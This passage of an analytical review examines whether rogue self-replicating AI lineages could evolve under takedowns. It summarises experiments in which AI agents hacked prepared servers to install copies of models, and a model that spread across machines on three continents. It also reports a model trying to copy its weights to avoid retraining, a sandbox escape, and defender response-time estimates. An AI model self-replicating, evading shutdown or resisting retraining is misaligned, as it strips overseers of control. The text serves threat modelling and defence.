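| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The weights of Claude and GPT stay with the companies that run them, so these models installed a Qwen model, which anyone can download, instead of copying themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 was easily the best at making copies, but it would be installing Qwen models, which made working copies in 19 per cent of runs. A lineage that began this way would probably slow down after one generation.

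Leaving out refusals also inflates some models' success rates. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs. If refusals count as failures, its success rate drops from 19 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5.4's drops from 33 to 15 per cent.

The new copies could make further copies. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 per cent of runs against a second target and 6 per cent against a third, again without refusals. The targets had different weaknesses, so the lower figures do not mean that the copies were getting worse. At these rates, a copy would need an average of 11 to 17 suitable targets to make one further copy.

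In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one rented machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The four machines were on three continents, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. This was a single successful chain, so it shows that such spread is possible but not how often it would work.

The researchers had made the hacking easy. Each server had one simple weakness, stored login details where the model could find them, and had no firewall or intrusion detection. It also had the graphics chips (GPUs) that the model needed to run, and the instructions told the model which server to attack. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with such chips would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Their results show how quickly a model can take over a suitable, undefended machine that it has been told to attack.

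They also mention that Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited real weaknesses and escaped a sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. The model did not transfer its weights or copy itself, so the escape did not start a lineage.

### Variation and speed in small language models

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested ways for models to reproduce that could introduce variation for selection to act on, unlike exact copying of the weights. In most of his experiments, the model writes out a short program, called its genome, which trains a new model to write out the same program. Mistakes in writing out the program are mutations, and offspring inherit any that leave it working. These models had only about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters and ran in a sandbox without network access.

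In one experiment, Hintze gave each of 100 models the same amount of computation. A model used part of it to train itself and the rest to produce offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. The first mutation to take over increased the computation needed for training by about a fifth, so a model that carried it had 21 offspring instead of 24. But 12 of the 21 were exact copies, compared with 2 of the 24.

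Selection favoured slightly fewer but much better offspring. This is evidence about the quality of copies rather than their timing, because all models in a generation reproduced at the same time and gained nothing by starting early.

In another run, Hintze chose parents only by how few resources they used in training. By generation 17, a mutant that barely trained held 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Takedowns would not select for speed in this way, because a rogue lineage gains nothing from making copies that fail.

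Even when copying takes few resources, a lineage can lose abilities it does not need in order to copy. In one lineage, Hintze selected for both accuracy and low resource use. The resources needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold, and the models lost attention, the component a language model uses to relate one part of a text to another. In a separate lineage, the first model could answer 100 factual questions, but the answers had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, the model answered only 84 of them.

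A rogue population under random removals might lose its concealment in the same way.

Hintze also let models copy their weights directly, with random changes. He started 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, and none adapted far to its task. At the highest rate, most populations died out as harmful mutations built up. Twelve others stopped mutating because two stray characters had disabled the line of code that changed the weights. A rogue lineage that stopped mutating like this could no longer evolve a different pace of copying, however heavy the takedowns became.

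Training a full-sized offspring would avoid exact copying, but it is slow. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial model, generate text and then trained a blank model on it. After about two days on a rented chip, the new model had recovered roughly a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on standard tests. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, agents made exact copies of a model 200 times as large in an hour or less. The lineages that copied fastest would therefore probably be those whose weights never changed.

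### Variation without different weights

Copies with the same weights can behave differently. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents controlled by GPT-4o-mini in a simulated landscape with plenty of energy to collect. An agent lost energy at every step, died if it ran out, and could use 150 units to produce an offspring. Nobody told the agents to reproduce, although reproduction was on their list of possible actions. Their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps, and few died.

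Most agents reproduced soon after reaching 150 units of energy, but a substantial minority saved more first. Masumori and Ikegami describe these as different reproductive strategies. All the agents had the same model and instructions, though, so the differences probably came from chance and from how much energy each agent found. If so, the offspring of agents that waited would be no more likely to wait than other offspring, and selection could not change the average pace of reproduction.

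Instructions are a more likely source of inherited differences. In another of their experiments, two agents had almost no energy left and no way to collect more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the instructions presented the situation as a game.

In the chain across three continents, each copy of Qwen3.6-27B gave the next one its original instructions unchanged. Air and colleagues found elsewhere that the framing of a task could determine whether a Qwen model refused it. If rogue copies sometimes reworded their instructions and passed the new wording on, lineages whose wording led to fewer refusals would make more copies. Selection could then speed up copying even if the weights stayed the same.

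Different models could also compete in the same outbreak. Suppose an outbreak began with equal numbers of Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-122B, and every copy tried to replicate once an hour, with no shortage of targets. At their measured success rates of 33 and 19 per cent, the smaller model would outnumber the larger by about 15 to 1 after a day. Random takedowns would not change that ratio. Once the smaller model had taken over, there would be no more differences between models for selection to act on.

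### The argument about evolvable AI

Several groups have treated self-copying AI as a distinct danger. Air and colleagues credit METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with introducing the rogue replication threat model in 2024. In this threat model, autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then made it a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a model's release. Measured success rates for self-copying rose over roughly the same period.

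Biologists have asked whether such systems could also evolve. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in the journal PNAS in 2026 that evolvable AI is a separate class of risk. They distinguished "breeder" settings, where people control which systems reproduce, from open "ecosystem" settings, where nobody does. Boudry replied that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but that they had overstated how close it was. The title of his letter called AI "domesticated, not feral", a view he and Friederich argued for at greater length in *The Selfish Machine?*.

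Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can also lose control. People can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. In a small example, Ofria's digital organisms passed his screen by copying slowly only when he tested them. Müller and colleagues also argue that a deceptive system could gain influence over people and use it to acquire the ability to reproduce with inherited variation.

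Müller and colleagues cite the tests by Pan and colleagues and Air and colleagues as evidence that the threat is near. These tests weaken any claim that AI systems cannot copy themselves without help. They are much weaker evidence that the copies would evolve, because the copies had the same weights as the original and nothing in the tests selected among them. Müller and colleagues accept that the copying seen so far "is not yet a consequence of evolution", but say it makes a transition to the ecosystem setting possible.

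Their other main argument is that governments should act before the evidence is complete, because some experts think the worst outcome could include the collapse of society. This precautionary argument concerns how to respond to the risk, so Boudry could accept it without changing his estimate of how soon rogue AI might evolve.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check an AI system for five properties, listed in the first column below. The other columns apply their list to the three experiments that come closest to a population.

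| Property | Air and colleagues, chain of copies | Hintze, population of 100 | Masumori and Ikegami, reproduction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes new copies by itself | Yes, on prepared servers | Yes, with training and sampling supplied by the sandbox | Yes, inside a simulation |
| Passes traits on | Weights, software and instructions | Genome | Same model and instructions for all |
| Has a source of variation | Small differences in set-up | Mistakes in writing the genome | Different timing, probably not inherited |
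| Faces selection | No | Yes, through a limited computing budget | Very little, because few agents died |
| Can act on outside systems | Yes, on test machines | No | No |

No experiment in the table had all five properties. Only Hintze's population clearly combined reproduction, inheritance, variation and selection, but its models were tiny and could not reach the outside world. The systems that could break into servers had little or no useful variation.

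Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of how instructions, memories and other components pass from one version of an agent to the next. Defenders could not expect such records from a rogue population, but records from authorised agents could show how often these components change and whether the changes affect copying. That would give defenders a starting estimate.

The argument over evolvable AI is mostly about whether selection would begin and gives little indication of what takedowns would favour afterwards. Rana and Singh list survival and evasion as possible selection pressures but do not connect them to a particular method of removal. METR's threat model, as Air and colleagues describe it, includes agents that evade shutdown, so it assumes concealment from the start rather than predicting that takedowns would produce it.

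Air and colleagues come closer to specifying how copies would be removed. They compare the time a model needs to make a copy, an hour or less, with the time people need to respond, and conclude that copies could appear faster than defenders could remove them. This resembles removal after a fixed delay, which favours early copying. But they also list signs that could reveal a copy, including network scanning and large file transfers. Defenders who watched for those signs would catch frequent copiers first, which could favour slower copying. The same population could therefore evolve in either direction, depending on which method removed more copies.

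Hintze assumes instead that a large language model's storage and computing needs would make its secret spread easy to detect. Takedowns based on those needs would favour smaller models, which also take less time to transfer and can run on more machines, so they might favour both speed and concealment. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the model with 27 billion parameters made working copies more often than the one with 122 billion, although the smaller model was also a newer release. This advantage probably ends when a model is too small to break into a machine.

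### Time and cost of a copy

Theoretical estimates of growth depend on how soon a copy can reproduce. Air and colleagues put the time for one replication at 30 to 60 minutes, but failed attempts make the real interval longer. If every attempt took 45 minutes, a model with a 33 per cent success rate would make a new copy every two and a quarter hours on average. At 6 per cent, it would take about twelve and a half hours. Both figures exclude the time spent searching for suitable targets. Zhou and Freeman's estimate for household devices, in which the number of copies doubles over days, may be more realistic.

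The cost of renting a server could give a copy a reason to delay copying itself. The smaller Qwen models run on a single data-centre chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or $24 to $48 a day. A copy on a hijacked server would not pay this and could start copying itself straight away. A copy that rented its own server would need an income before it could pay to run more copies. The UK AI Security Institute found that models do relatively well on simplified tasks of this kind, but did not establish whether they could earn money steadily for weeks.

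### What would limit the population

The shortage of suitable machines is the best-supported limit. According to Air and colleagues, only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have the right chips, so a rogue population of today's capable models might run out of hosts while it was still fairly small. Crowding could then begin early, and copies that held on to their machines might do better than those that copied themselves quickly.

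That depends on whether an established copy can keep newcomers out, which none of these experiments tested. Two results hint that it might not be able to. Pan and colleagues saw systems shut down other programs that conflicted with their attempts to replicate, and agents in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation sometimes killed rivals for energy.

The limit is also likely to loosen. Air and colleagues expect the newest small Qwen models to fit on high-end home graphics cards. If capable models keep shrinking, an outbreak would have many more available hosts and could spend longer in the stage of free growth, which favors fast copying.

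### Removal risk and the pace of copying

Nobody seems to have measured how a rogue copy's risk of removal changes with its rate of copying. The best available figure, cited by Air and colleagues, is much cruder: organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. If detection were equally likely at any time and led immediately to removal, defenders would remove about 7 per cent of copies a day.

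Such a slow response would barely affect a fast lineage. A copy that reproduced every twelve and a half hours would make 1.9 new copies a day, and removals would lower the lineage's daily growth rate by only 0.07. The lineage would shrink only if defenders removed half of all copies within about nine hours of their start. For a lineage that reproduced every two and a quarter hours, they would have about an hour and a half. Real defenders might have longer, because searching for targets would slow the copies down. They might also notice an overloaded GPU server sooner than an ordinary break-in.

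The average response time still does not show which copying pace takedowns would favour. To find out, researchers would have to run the same agent on a monitored test network at several copying rates and record how soon the alarms detected it. As in the simple model, the answer depends on whether the risk rises faster than the copying rate.

More skilled models need fewer attempts for each new copy. At its measured success rate, Qwen3.5-122B would need about five attempts on average, while Qwen3.6-27B would need three. In the earlier mathematical model, where risk rises with the square of the number of attempts, that improvement alone would triple the best copying rate, and defenders would have to triple their effort to bring it back down. A rogue population that switched to better models could therefore copy faster even while a takedown campaign pushed each model to slow down.

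### Planning or inheritance

An agent may also change how fast it copies itself without any evolution. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the language models tested tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure. In another, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 per cent in the comparison group. Whether a system tries to copy itself can therefore depend heavily on what it has learned about its situation.

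Agents also differ in how they respond to danger. Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure, sometimes by a route through lethal poison. GPT-4o complied in every trial with a safe route but in only a third of the trials with poison, while Claude Sonnet 4 complied in every trial of both kinds. An agent like GPT-4o might slow its copying as soon as it learned of a takedown, and one like Claude Sonnet 4 might keep copying as instructed. This is only a guess, because the poison test did not involve reproduction.

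Defenders could test for an inherited slower pace more easily than Reznick could with guppies. They could restart a captured copy in an isolated network, with and without its notes and instructions, and compare it with a copy captured before the campaign. If it copied slowly only when its notes mentioned takedowns, the agent was probably responding to news of them. If the notes made no difference but its instructions did, the lineage might have inherited a slower pace. Notes that pass from parent to offspring would blur the distinction, because the next generation could inherit one agent's plan.
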